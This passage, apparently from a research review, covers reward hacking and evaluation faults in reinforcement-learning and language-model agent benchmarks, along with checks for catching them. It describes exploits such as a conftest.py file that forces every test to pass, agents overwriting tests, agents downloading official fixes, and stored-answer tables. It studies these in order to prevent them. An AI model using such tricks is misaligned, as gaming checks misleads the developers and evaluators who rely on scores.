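They also recommend keeping the true reward separate from any shaping, the extra reward that guides learning. One safe kind, potential-based shaping, assigns a value to every situation and rewards the agent for the change in value at each step. Without discounting, a boat that circles back to where it started gains no net shaping reward. DeepMind (2020) cites CoastRunners as a case where shaping without this property changed the best policy.

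Reading the reward formula doesn't reveal faults that lie outside it. HalfCheetah's formula looks harmless unless the reader considers that the agent might cartwheel, and it doesn't show the numerical errors that made the cartwheels so fast.

### Bounding the score

The next step is to work out the highest score that the rules or the laws of physics allow. A player wins Breakout by clearing two levels worth 432 points each (Foley, Tosch and colleagues, 2018, *Toybox*), so any score above 864 would point to a bug or a reporting error. Likewise, the cartwheeling HalfCheetah's average speed of 50 meters per second should prompt a check of how the robot is moving.

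Scores that are possible but come too easily are also suspect. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes how a researcher named Feldt used simulated evolution to design a system that brakes landing aircraft with a cable. Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. They created a force so large that it broke the simulator's force calculation. The final score alone looked excellent, but checking the braking force against a limit at every step would have caught the fault.

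Calculating the maximum possible score takes a few minutes when the scoring rules are simple, but this check misses faults that produce believable scores. The CoastRunners boat scored only 20 percent higher than human players, and an agent that wins at Pong by following the opponent's paddle can't exceed the game's normal maximum of 21.

### Watching the best episodes and some random ones

A few minutes of video is enough to catch most visible faults. Irpan (2018) points out that people recognize the HalfCheetah on its back as a failure because they can see it, while the agent receives only a list of numbers and a reward. Irpan also describes a text summarizer that Salesforce trained by RL to increase ROUGE, an automatic measure of summary quality. It got the highest ROUGE score of the models compared, but its summaries contained fragments such as "In 11 races. . The race." The researchers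 used a different model in the end.

The choice of episodes matters. Of the 30 test episodes that Chrabaszcz and colleagues ran with their best Q\*bert agent, 22 ended with a low score. Someone who watched three at random would have had a 38 percent chance of seeing only low-scoring ones:

$$\frac{22}{30} \times \frac{21}{29} \times \frac{20}{28} \approx 0.38$$

The top-scoring episode would have shown the blinking cubes immediately. But anyone who watched only that episode would have thought the agent could do this every time, so random episodes are needed too. The spread of the scores was also a warning sign. Their standard deviation was 433,050, far more than their mean of 263,242, which suggests a mixture of two very different kinds of episode.

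Shortcuts are hard to spot on video. The Pong agents looked like good players, and a CoinRun agent that runs to the right collects the coin in every ordinary level.

### Recording a second outcome

A program can record whether the agent completed the task, separately from the reward. In OpenAI's CoastRunners experiment, a count of finished races would have been zero or close to it. Recording this takes a few lines of code if the environment provides the information. Otherwise, someone has to extract the information from the console's memory or label videos by hand.

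Results should include both the return and a measure of task performance. Of the eight driving papers with shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues studied in detail, only three reported the return. The others gave measures such as collisions, which are useful but don't show whether a car crashed because it had learned badly or because its reward penalized crashes too little. A high return with many collisions would indicate that the reward was at fault.

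Recording a second outcome doesn't expose a fault when the agent also achieves that outcome. Pong agents that follow the opponent's paddle do win, so recording wins would add no information beyond the score.

### Running a blind baseline

A blind baseline takes at least one extra set of training runs, though some take little compute. For example, a standard search program needs only the final return of each episode to tune the oscillators that Raffin and colleagues used for walking robots.

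This check would have revealed before release that a policy that observes only the timestep can win many StarCraft battles in SMAC. It would not have caught the cartwheeling HalfCheetah, because the oscillators score low on that task whether the full agent runs or cartwheels.

### Altering the environment, and Toybox's acceptance tests

An agent that relies on memorized moves or a shortcut should do worse when the environment changes in a way that wouldn't trouble a competent player. HackAtari makes such changes in the original games. Toybox, which Atrey and colleagues used to test saliency maps, is a set of rewritten games that an experimenter can pause at any point, edit and resume.

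Foley and colleagues used it to give agents acceptance tests, which in software engineering are tests a product must pass before its buyer accepts it. They turned three common beliefs about Breakout agents into requirements. An agent had to be able to quickly remove a single remaining brick, be able to return the ball from any starting angle, and seek out tunnels through the wall. They tested two PPO agents, one trained for 10 million steps and the other for 50 million. The first averaged 407 points and the second 777, about 90 percent of the maximum.

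For each brick, the tunnel test removed all the others in its column, leaving a tunnel that needed one more hit. Each agent had one life and the equivalent of four minutes of play, and the experimenters ran 30 trials for each condition. An agent that seeks tunnels should finish one quickly wherever it is, but the median time ranged from 17 steps for some bricks to 400 for others. The agent with less training kept sending the ball to the right side of the screen, and the other tended to send it to the center column. Foley and colleagues concluded that neither agent met the tunnel requirement.

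The agents did better with unfamiliar starting angles. The more experienced one cleared the level at least once from nearly every angle, although it sometimes bounced a vertical ball off the middle of its paddle repeatedly without making progress. Its 777 points are therefore good evidence that it can return the ball, but not that it plans tunnels. Failing the tunnel test refutes a claim about the agent's strategy without invalidating its score, because an agent can win without tunnels.

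Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019), in a follow-up also called *Toybox*, tested whether an Amidar agent had learned to avoid enemies. Enemies normally follow fixed loops. The researchers made them bounce around the board, turn at random or chase the player, and in some trials also disabled the jump that lets a player get past an enemy. Without the jump, the agent still did about as well against the usual loops but died quickly under all three new rules. The researchers concluded that it had memorized the enemies' paths more than it had learned to avoid enemies. Random movement is a fairer test of this than chasing, which also makes the game harder.

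Each of these tests took under 200 lines of code. Rebuilding the games took more work, and the copies aren't exact, so Tosch and colleagues trained ten agents with each of three algorithms on both the originals and the copies. The rankings were roughly the same in Breakout and Amidar. Their Space Invaders has only the first level, so its scores can't be compared with the original's.

*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which uses an earlier Amidar simulator, distinguishes three kinds of situations: those the agent gets into on its own, those it could reach but doesn't, and those no play could produce. Failure in the third kind is the weakest criticism of an agent, since it will never face such a situation in the game. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents test cases meant to expose faults in any policy, so that a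 team doesn't need to design new ones for every agent.

Testing an agent in an altered environment may not reveal a loophole that survives the change. For example, the CoastRunners boat would presumably still circle the lagoon if its color were changed.

### Rerunning in another simulator or version

Running the same policy under different physics tests whether the score depends on one simulator's errors. Sometimes this requires changing only one setting, such as sliding in Habitat. Moving a robot to a different physics engine takes much longer, and the score may then change for reasons other than errors, such as a different model of friction. Comparing MuJoCo versions would have exposed the Ant robot's missing contact forces.

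The check fails when both programs contain the same fault. The Q\*bert trick also works on an original console, so a perfect second emulator would have reproduced it.

### Searching for exploits before release

Finally, a benchmark's designers can have an optimizer or an AI agent search for high scores by any means, then inspect what it finds. Zhang and colleagues did this by accident when their automatic tuning discovered the HalfCheetah cartwheel. Their random search alone tried 40 settings per experiment, each with its own training run, so a search like this can easily take more compute than producing the result it checks. The type of search also matters, since tuning with backtracking never found the cartwheel.

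Wang and colleagues offer designers of language-model benchmarks a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions and BenchJack. One of BenchJack's exploits gets a passing score on almost every task in SWE-bench Verified by adding a nine-line file named conftest.py. The testing program automatically loads any file with that name, and this one changes every test result to a pass. The benchmark restores its own test files before grading but leaves new files that the agent has added.

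Wang and colleagues then had a coding agent repair each benchmark and ran BenchJack again. Almost all the original exploits stopped working, but BenchJack found new ones, and the share of hackable tasks fell by more than half in only four of the ten benchmarks. Where the agent being tested and the checker share a computer, as in Terminal-Bench, fixing one flaw left others exploitable. In the four better-designed benchmarks, three rounds of attack and repair brought the share of hackable tasks below 10 percent, and in WebArena and OSWorld it reached zero.

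Zero here means that BenchJack found nothing more. The same coding tool, Claude Code, made both the attacks and the repairs, so a stronger attacker might still succeed. Repairs can also make a checker reject good work, so Zeng and colleagues confirm after each repair that a legitimate solution can still pass.

A search for high scores is unlikely to find a shortcut that scores the same as the intended behavior. For example, it would not reveal that an agent playing Pong relies on the position of the opponent's paddle.

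### The checks and the four kinds of divergence

Nobody appears to have measured how often each check succeeds. These ratings are judgments based on the documented cases.

| Check | Reward loophole | Simulator artifact | Protocol artifact | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the formula | Good | Poor | Fair, for rules on ending episodes | Poor |
| Bound the score | Fair | Good if the score is extreme | Fair | Poor |
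| Watch episodes | Good | Good if the fault is visible | Poor | Poor |
| Record a second outcome | Good | Fair | Poor | Poor |
| Run a blind baseline | Poor | Poor | Good | Fair |
| Alter the environment | Fair | Fair | Good | Good if someone suspects the cue |
| Rerun elsewhere | Poor | Good | Fair | Poor |
| Search for exploits | Good | Good | Fair | Poor |

Shortcuts are the hardest to catch. Six of the eight checks are poor at it, including all four of the cheapest.

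### An imagined record in HalfCheetah

Suppose a team reports that its new method averages 18,000 in HalfCheetah over five training runs, and concludes that the method taught the robot to run faster than any earlier method did. For comparison, *ALMAB-DC* (2026) lists average returns from 6,370 to 9,602 for six ways of tuning an agent on this task, and SAC scored about 10,500 in Raffin and colleagues' experiments. All the findings in this example are invented.

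The team first checks the formula for the score. At 18 meters per second, running, sliding on the back and cartwheeling would all earn about the same score, so the score alone doesn't show that the agent is running.

Control costs take at most 600 points, so the average speed is between 18 and 18.6 meters per second, or about 65 kilometers per hour. This bound is inconclusive because a real cheetah can run that fast, but this robot may not be able to. Looking at each run separately is more useful, since it shows that three runs average 11,000 points and the other two average 28,500.

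The team then spends about eight minutes watching ten episodes, the best one and a random one from each run. The three slower robots run on their feet and the two faster ones cartwheel. This fits a remark in *Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimisation for Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2020) that the robot tends to turn upside down as its speed increases.

To be sure the ten episodes are typical, the team needs a second outcome that a program can record. The Farama Foundation's documentation lists the angle of the robot's body among the 17 numbers the agent observes, with no upper or lower limit. Each full turn changes the angle by 2π (about 6.28) radians, so a robot that has cartwheeled 200 times in one direction ends about 1,257 radians from its starting angle. A robot that slides on its back stays near 3.14 radians. The program can therefore use the angle to sort every test episode without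 video.

A blind baseline adds little information here. The oscillators, which follow a fixed rhythm, reached about 4,000 with a large training budget, and the three legitimate runs scored well above that.

Next the team alters the robot's body. *PerSim* (2021) scaled HalfCheetah's mass and damping from 0.2 to 1.8 times a reference value, but even a sound policy could fail at those extremes, so a 10 percent change is a better first test. The runners slow down slightly and the cartwheelers fall over, which shows that cartwheeling is fragile but not that it is physically impossible.

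Rerunning the agents with finer physics tests that more directly. By default, the simulator advances in steps of 0.01 seconds and the agent acts every five steps. The Farama Foundation's version 5 lets users change both the robot's model file and the number of steps per action. Halving the step to 0.005 seconds and doubling the steps per action to ten makes the simulated motion more precise while the agent still acts every 0.05 seconds. The runners still score about 11,000, but the cartwheelers drop from 28,500 to 15,000, so much of the cartwheelers' speed depended on the coarser time step.

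The team should also rerun the methods it claims to beat, using the same version of the benchmark and tuning them as carefully as its own. Patterson and colleagues found that the paper introducing SAC had under-reported the HalfCheetah score of a rival method, DDPG. They also came closest to SAC's published results when they kept only the best 5 of 30 training runs, which they call bad practice and did only to attempt a reproduction. With only five runs, a method's score could be too high or too low by chance.

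Finally, the team tunes SAC with a search that tolerates stumbles, and some SAC agents learn to cartwheel too. The new method's record therefore mostly reflected how often each method's agents learned to cartwheel. The new method's three runs without cartwheels reached about 11 meters per second, slightly faster than SAC's usual result, but dropping the two cartwheelers would leave a small, selected sample. A fairer comparison would retrain both methods with a rule that ends the episode when the body tilts more than 90 degrees, as the 2020 control paper did, and report the scores as results on a new task.

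### Someone has to state the task

The Farama Foundation's page gives the goal as making the cheetah "run forward (right) as fast as possible", but the formula rewards only forward speed, whether or not the cheetah runs. The robot's cartwheels could therefore be defended as meeting the goal. Someone has to judge whether "run" was a requirement or just a convenient verb, because this can't be settled by a test.

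Most of the checks depend on people to define correct behavior. *Gimitest* (2026), a tool for testing RL policies, relies on people to supply test oracles, the rules that determine whether an outcome is correct. Foley and colleagues leave open whether their three requirements capture what people mean by learning to play Breakout. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive method for validating driving rewards apart from Knox and colleagues' checks. It also describes checking by hand for every undesired behavior as impractical in a task as complex as driving.

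Some checks don't require a full statement of the task. Limits on speed or force come from physics, and a tester can halve the time step without deciding how a cheetah should move. For other checks, a partial statement of the task can be enough. Knox and colleagues found a fault in seven rewards without defining good driving, using one comparison that hardly anyone would dispute. Metamorphic tests, which *Gimitest* also covers, similarly rely on an expected relation between two runs, such as that removing obstacles shouldn't lower the score.

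*Position* (2026) proposes building up such knowledge by repeatedly testing agents' behavior and turning newly found faults into training signals or selection rules. This seems sensible, but an agent trained on a test may learn only to satisfy that test, so the team would have to keep some tests out of training. The method would also still depend on someone thinking of the right comparison. For example, before 2024, few people would have thought to specify that a good Pong player should cope with an opponent that stands still.

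## Are benchmarks and results checked before publication?

### What RL papers report

There seems to be no published count of how many RL papers describe what their agents do, release videos or report a second outcome besides the return. The closest is a survey by Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research*. They found 188 RL papers from the 2022 NeurIPS conference, set aside those that were mainly theory, and recorded which kinds of experiment the other 144 contained:

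| Kind of experiment | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking (comparing two or more methods) | 131 | 91% |
| Ablation (varying a method's settings or parts) | 73 | 51% |
| Scientific tests of how a method works | 51 | 35% |
| Qualitative illustrations or examples | 49 | 34% |

A paper can appear in several rows. Descriptions and pictures of behavior would mostly be counted in the last row, so perhaps a third of the papers included any. The last two rows add up to 100, so at least 44 papers (31 percent) appear in neither, and their readers probably had little besides scores to judge by. Some researchers may have watched their agents without writing about it, so the survey is better evidence of what papers report than of what researchers check.

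Patterson and colleagues compare agents to laboratory rats and imagine an experimenter recording how long a rat takes in a maze, how many wrong turns it makes and how frustrated it seems. But their own examples with RL agents mostly report the return. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists "reward-only reporting" among common evaluation failures but gives no figure for how common it is.

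Much of the advice to researchers is about statistics. Jordan and colleagues ran eight algorithms on 14 small environments, about 334,000 times for each pair, then drew small samples from those runs to see how often the usual confidence intervals were wrong. They advise against trusting these intervals with fewer than 100 runs per algorithm and environment, and found that identifying the best algorithm could take 1,000 or more. Highly cited papers often use one, three or five runs. More runs would make a ranking more reliable, but nobody could tell from the scores of a thousand CoastRunners runs that the boat was going in circles. Jordan and colleagues also recommend experiments on how a method works, some of which need far less computing.

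Castro makes six recommendations to researchers. Four are to state details, such as the discount factor, the length of training and how the software corresponds to the mathematics. The fifth is to analyze results game by game, and the sixth is to prefer benchmarks that are well understood, varied, extensible and free of experimenter bias. The six recommendations do not explicitly include describing what the agents do.

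Castro argues that environments made independently of RL help avoid faulty rewards, and cites OpenAI's article about CoastRunners. But CoastRunners was itself made independently of RL, as a game for people to play, so it is a counterexample.

Reporting is also incomplete for language-model agents. *More Methods, Better Agents?* (2026) examined the papers behind ten methods for training such agents. Each paper omitted at least one of repeated evaluation, failures during training, and measured computing cost.

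### Have researchers adopted the corrected versions?

Nobody appears to have measured what share of Atari papers use sticky actions, the random repeats that break up memorized sequences of moves, but software defaults have shifted toward using them. *Dopamine* (2018), which introduced a library for RL research, found that sticky actions typically lowered scores but left Rainbow ahead of DQN. The library turned them on by default, and Castro reports that the ALE now does too.

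By default, the ALE also limits agents to the joystick actions that have an effect in each game. According to *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025), most research with sticky actions still uses these smaller sets, which should make the games easier. Some researchers also tell the agent when it has lost a life, and *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) says their results can't validly be compared with others. Results from two papers that both use sticky actions may therefore come from different tests.

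Papers may also differ in how they choose a final score. *ChainerRL* (2019) describes some papers that report the best average from any evaluation during training, and others that rerun the network that achieved it and report the new score. Under the first rule, evaluating more often gives an agent more chances to get a lucky score. *Deep Double Q-learning* averages the last three evaluations, and warns that older rules should be expected to give higher scores.

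Researchers still compare new runs with old published scores. The main results in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) are for games without sticky actions, which randomly repeat the agent's previous action. An appendix repeats the results with sticky actions in both training and testing. The agent still beat the human baseline, which is good evidence that it hadn't just memorized moves. But the appendix's scores for two rival methods, MuZero and Muesli, come from those methods' own papers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) found non-standard evaluation rules in papers on Atari 100k, a test of learning from about two hours of play.

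There is no adoption rate for the corrected MuJoCo robots either, but individual papers show that several versions are in use at once. Some researchers noticed the missing contact forces early. *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics* (2020) warned that the missing forces made results incomparable with earlier work, and *Automating Control of Overestimation Bias for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) repeated the warning. Both papers used the older MuJoCo 1.5 to avoid the problem.

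*Maximum diffusion reinforcement learning* (2023) used version 3 of Ant, without contact forces in the observations and with the upright bonus set to zero. *Understanding when Dynamics-Invariant Data Augmentations Benefit Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Updates* (2023) used version 4 of four robots and found that some lacked the symmetry they should have. One cause was uneven physics in the robots' description files. This is consistent with the unequal friction in Walker2d's feet, which version 5 corrects.

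*Population-Free Pareto Tracking for Sample-Efficient Multi-Policy MORL* (2025) uses version 5 and mentions its correction of the upright bonus. It also replaces the rewards. Its speed reward for HalfCheetah is

$$R_1 = \min(0.5\,v,\; 2)$$

where v is forward speed in meters per second. The reward stops rising at 4 meters per second, much as the DeepMind Control Suite's stops at 10, so the scores can't be compared with other HalfCheetah results, even those from version 5.

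### Language-model benchmarks

Researchers have made more systematic counts for language model benchmarks. Neither of the two reviews below sampled classic RL suites such as Atari, MuJoCo or Procgen, so their rates don't apply to those suites.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences. The researchers narrowed down an initial 46,114 papers by keyword and with an AI filter, and 29 experts then chose and assessed the final set. Of the 445 papers, 78 percent defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, 53 percent presented evidence of construct validity, and 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

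The 53 percent includes any paper that offered some evidence of validity, even if only an argument that the tasks are realistic. A benchmark may be valid even if its designers never argue for it. Two reviewers assessed 46 of the papers separately, and their agreement beyond chance was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect), so small differences between these percentages mean little.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, applied their Agentic Benchmark Checklist to ten popular benchmarks for agents. The checklist covers task validity (only an agent with the intended ability can solve the task) and outcome validity (the checker's result matches real success). Seven benchmarks had faults in task validity, seven had faults in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how results were reported. Eight included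 no acknowledgment of weaknesses in their design or implementation.

Zhu and colleagues then measured how far some of the faults could shift a score:

| Benchmark | Fault | Error in percentage points | Whose score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the tests | Up to 100 too high | An agent that cheats |
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing passes the impossible tasks | 38 too high | An agent that returns empty replies |
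| KernelBench | Tests vary the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | 31 too high | Programs from earlier research |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed after release | 28 too low | A leading open agent |

The first two rows show how much an agent could gain from the fault, and the last two show errors in the results of real systems. The SWE-Lancer figure is therefore not evidence that published SWE-Lancer scores were wrong.

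Testing a blind baseline would have caught the fault in τ-bench. The airline tasks include requests that an agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and for these tasks the checker passes any agent that leaves the records unchanged. An agent that returned empty replies scored 38 percent, compared with 35 percent for one based on GPT-4o.

### How developers screened training tasks in 2026

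Companies that train language models with RL have begun to publish how they screen their training tasks. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes the most elaborate screening before training, which was done at Xiaomi. The developers removed leftover build files and later code history, restricted network access, and told an agent to look for exploits, guided by examples from earlier experiments. The agent found many exploits that the developers had not seen. They closed these and reran the agent until it could not find a successful exploit in any environment.

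A grading model set the reward to zero whenever it confirmed a hack, and confirmed hacks stayed below 2 percent of attempts throughout training. Each training step used 1,568 prompts with 16 attempts at each, or about 25,000 attempts, so 2 percent would be about 500 hacks per step.

The true rate could be higher than 2 percent because Xiaomi counted only the hacks it detected. For many coding tasks, the grading model compares the 16 attempts only if some passed and others failed, so it would miss a leak that all 16 used. However, the developers drop such groups from training and audit trajectories separately. The 2 percent is also a share of all attempts, including failures. If half passed, it would correspond to 4 percent of passes.

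Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, give the most detailed account of what goes wrong. They trained a model to work in teams of up to nine agents across 147 environments. They audited the environments before training, then made 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories (the code projects that contain them) during the run. These are the categories they classed as reward hacks, with the number of repositories that needed a fix:

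| Fault | Repositories | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answers leaked in feedback | 60 | Failed submissions got back the names of the hidden tests |
| Constant answers score well | 16 | A program that always printed "error" earned 75 percent of the best honest score |
| Work handed to a forbidden tool | 15 | A server supposedly written in Rust started one written in Python |
| Solutions recoverable from the environment | 14 | The version history contained the official fix |
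| Poorly designed rewards | 11 | The reward grew with the number of tool calls |
| Stored answers | 2 | A compiler looked up the expected outputs in a table |

The categories overlap, and the total of 305 includes many fixes that had nothing to do with hacking. For example, 49 repositories had faults that ended sessions early, and 34 had broken tasks or incorrect grading.

*IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes similar protections. Its developers cleaned the environments, blocked suspicious commands while the agent worked, and excluded confirmed hacks from training. For coding tasks, they also required a reference solution to pass and a do-nothing solution to fail, which would have exposed the τ-bench fault. They give no rates, so it's hard to judge how well these measures worked.

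### Why screening before training missed faults

Zarov and colleagues call the model in training "the most thorough auditor", and they first found many of their categories in its attempts rather than in code review. One reason is the number of attempts. Each audit round covered between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions, or roughly 70 to 700 per environment. An exploit that occurs in one session in 500 has a 96 percent chance of not appearing in 20 trial runs, but it will probably appear within a few audit rounds. RL then rewards the exploit, which makes it more common.

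After Zarov and colleagues removed the official fixes from the code history in one set of tasks, agents instead downloaded them from GitHub in 24 of 66 sessions. Those sessions averaged a reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest. An audit of the code history alone would have missed these downloads.

Some safeguards didn't work as their designers assumed. The Rust server could start a Python server because the program meant to confine the Rust server had never started successfully, and the grader ran anyway.

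In the compiler task, the designers expected that an agent might store answers, so they tested each compiler on altered programs. But they changed only names and spacing, and the agent's table of stored answers didn't depend on either. It matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best legitimate compiler scored 289. When the designers also rewrote numbers and added redundant code, the table failed on 98.6 percent of the programs.

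Screening may also be less complete than it seems. Zarov and colleagues found that 519 of 2,698 coding tasks from MiMo (19 percent) still contained the solution. They don't say which MiMo release the tasks came from, so these may not be tasks that passed the screening for MiMo-V2.6.

Stricter checks also caused faults of their own. Zarov and colleagues had to correct wrongly blocked work or hidden results in 23 repositories.

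### Incentives to look, and to tell

Nobody seems to have measured how often researchers notice that a benchmark score doesn't reflect the intended task and don't report it. Castro argues that "superhuman" results led the field to reward performance over understanding. If so, researchers who check their own record scores risk finding them invalid and losing out to rivals who publish without checking.

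Researchers sometimes report exploits in their own results, as with the Q\*bert bug, the HalfCheetah cartwheels and the cars that stopped early in CARLA. But these cases are weak evidence of what researchers do when an exploit would invalidate a paper's main claim. The first two were interesting findings in papers whose main claims didn't depend on them, and the CARLA entrants kept their leaderboard places.

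Disappointing results probably get more scrutiny than good ones. *PhySA* (2026) presents a method for making simulated humanoids walk more smoothly, which reduced roughness by 59.5 percent in MuJoCo but had no significant benefit on a different robot. The researchers looked for the cause and found that they had copied the 1.1-meter height threshold for the upright bonus to the second robot, which is only 0.793 meters tall. That robot could never earn the bonus and lost 10 points at every step. They corrected the threshold to 0.61 meters and published the failure. If the same mistake had improved the result, they would have had less reason to look for it.

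Companies that train models have a stronger reason to check their training tasks than to question the benchmarks on which they report good scores, because a model that learns to cheat is a worse product. IQuest-Q1's developers screened their training tasks carefully, but they still list SWE-Bench Pro among their main results, although OpenAI had already estimated that about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks are broken. IQuest-Q1 scored 57.5 percent, and the four other open models in the comparison scored between 57.3 and 59.4 percent. The developers measured some of these scores themselves and took the others from published results.
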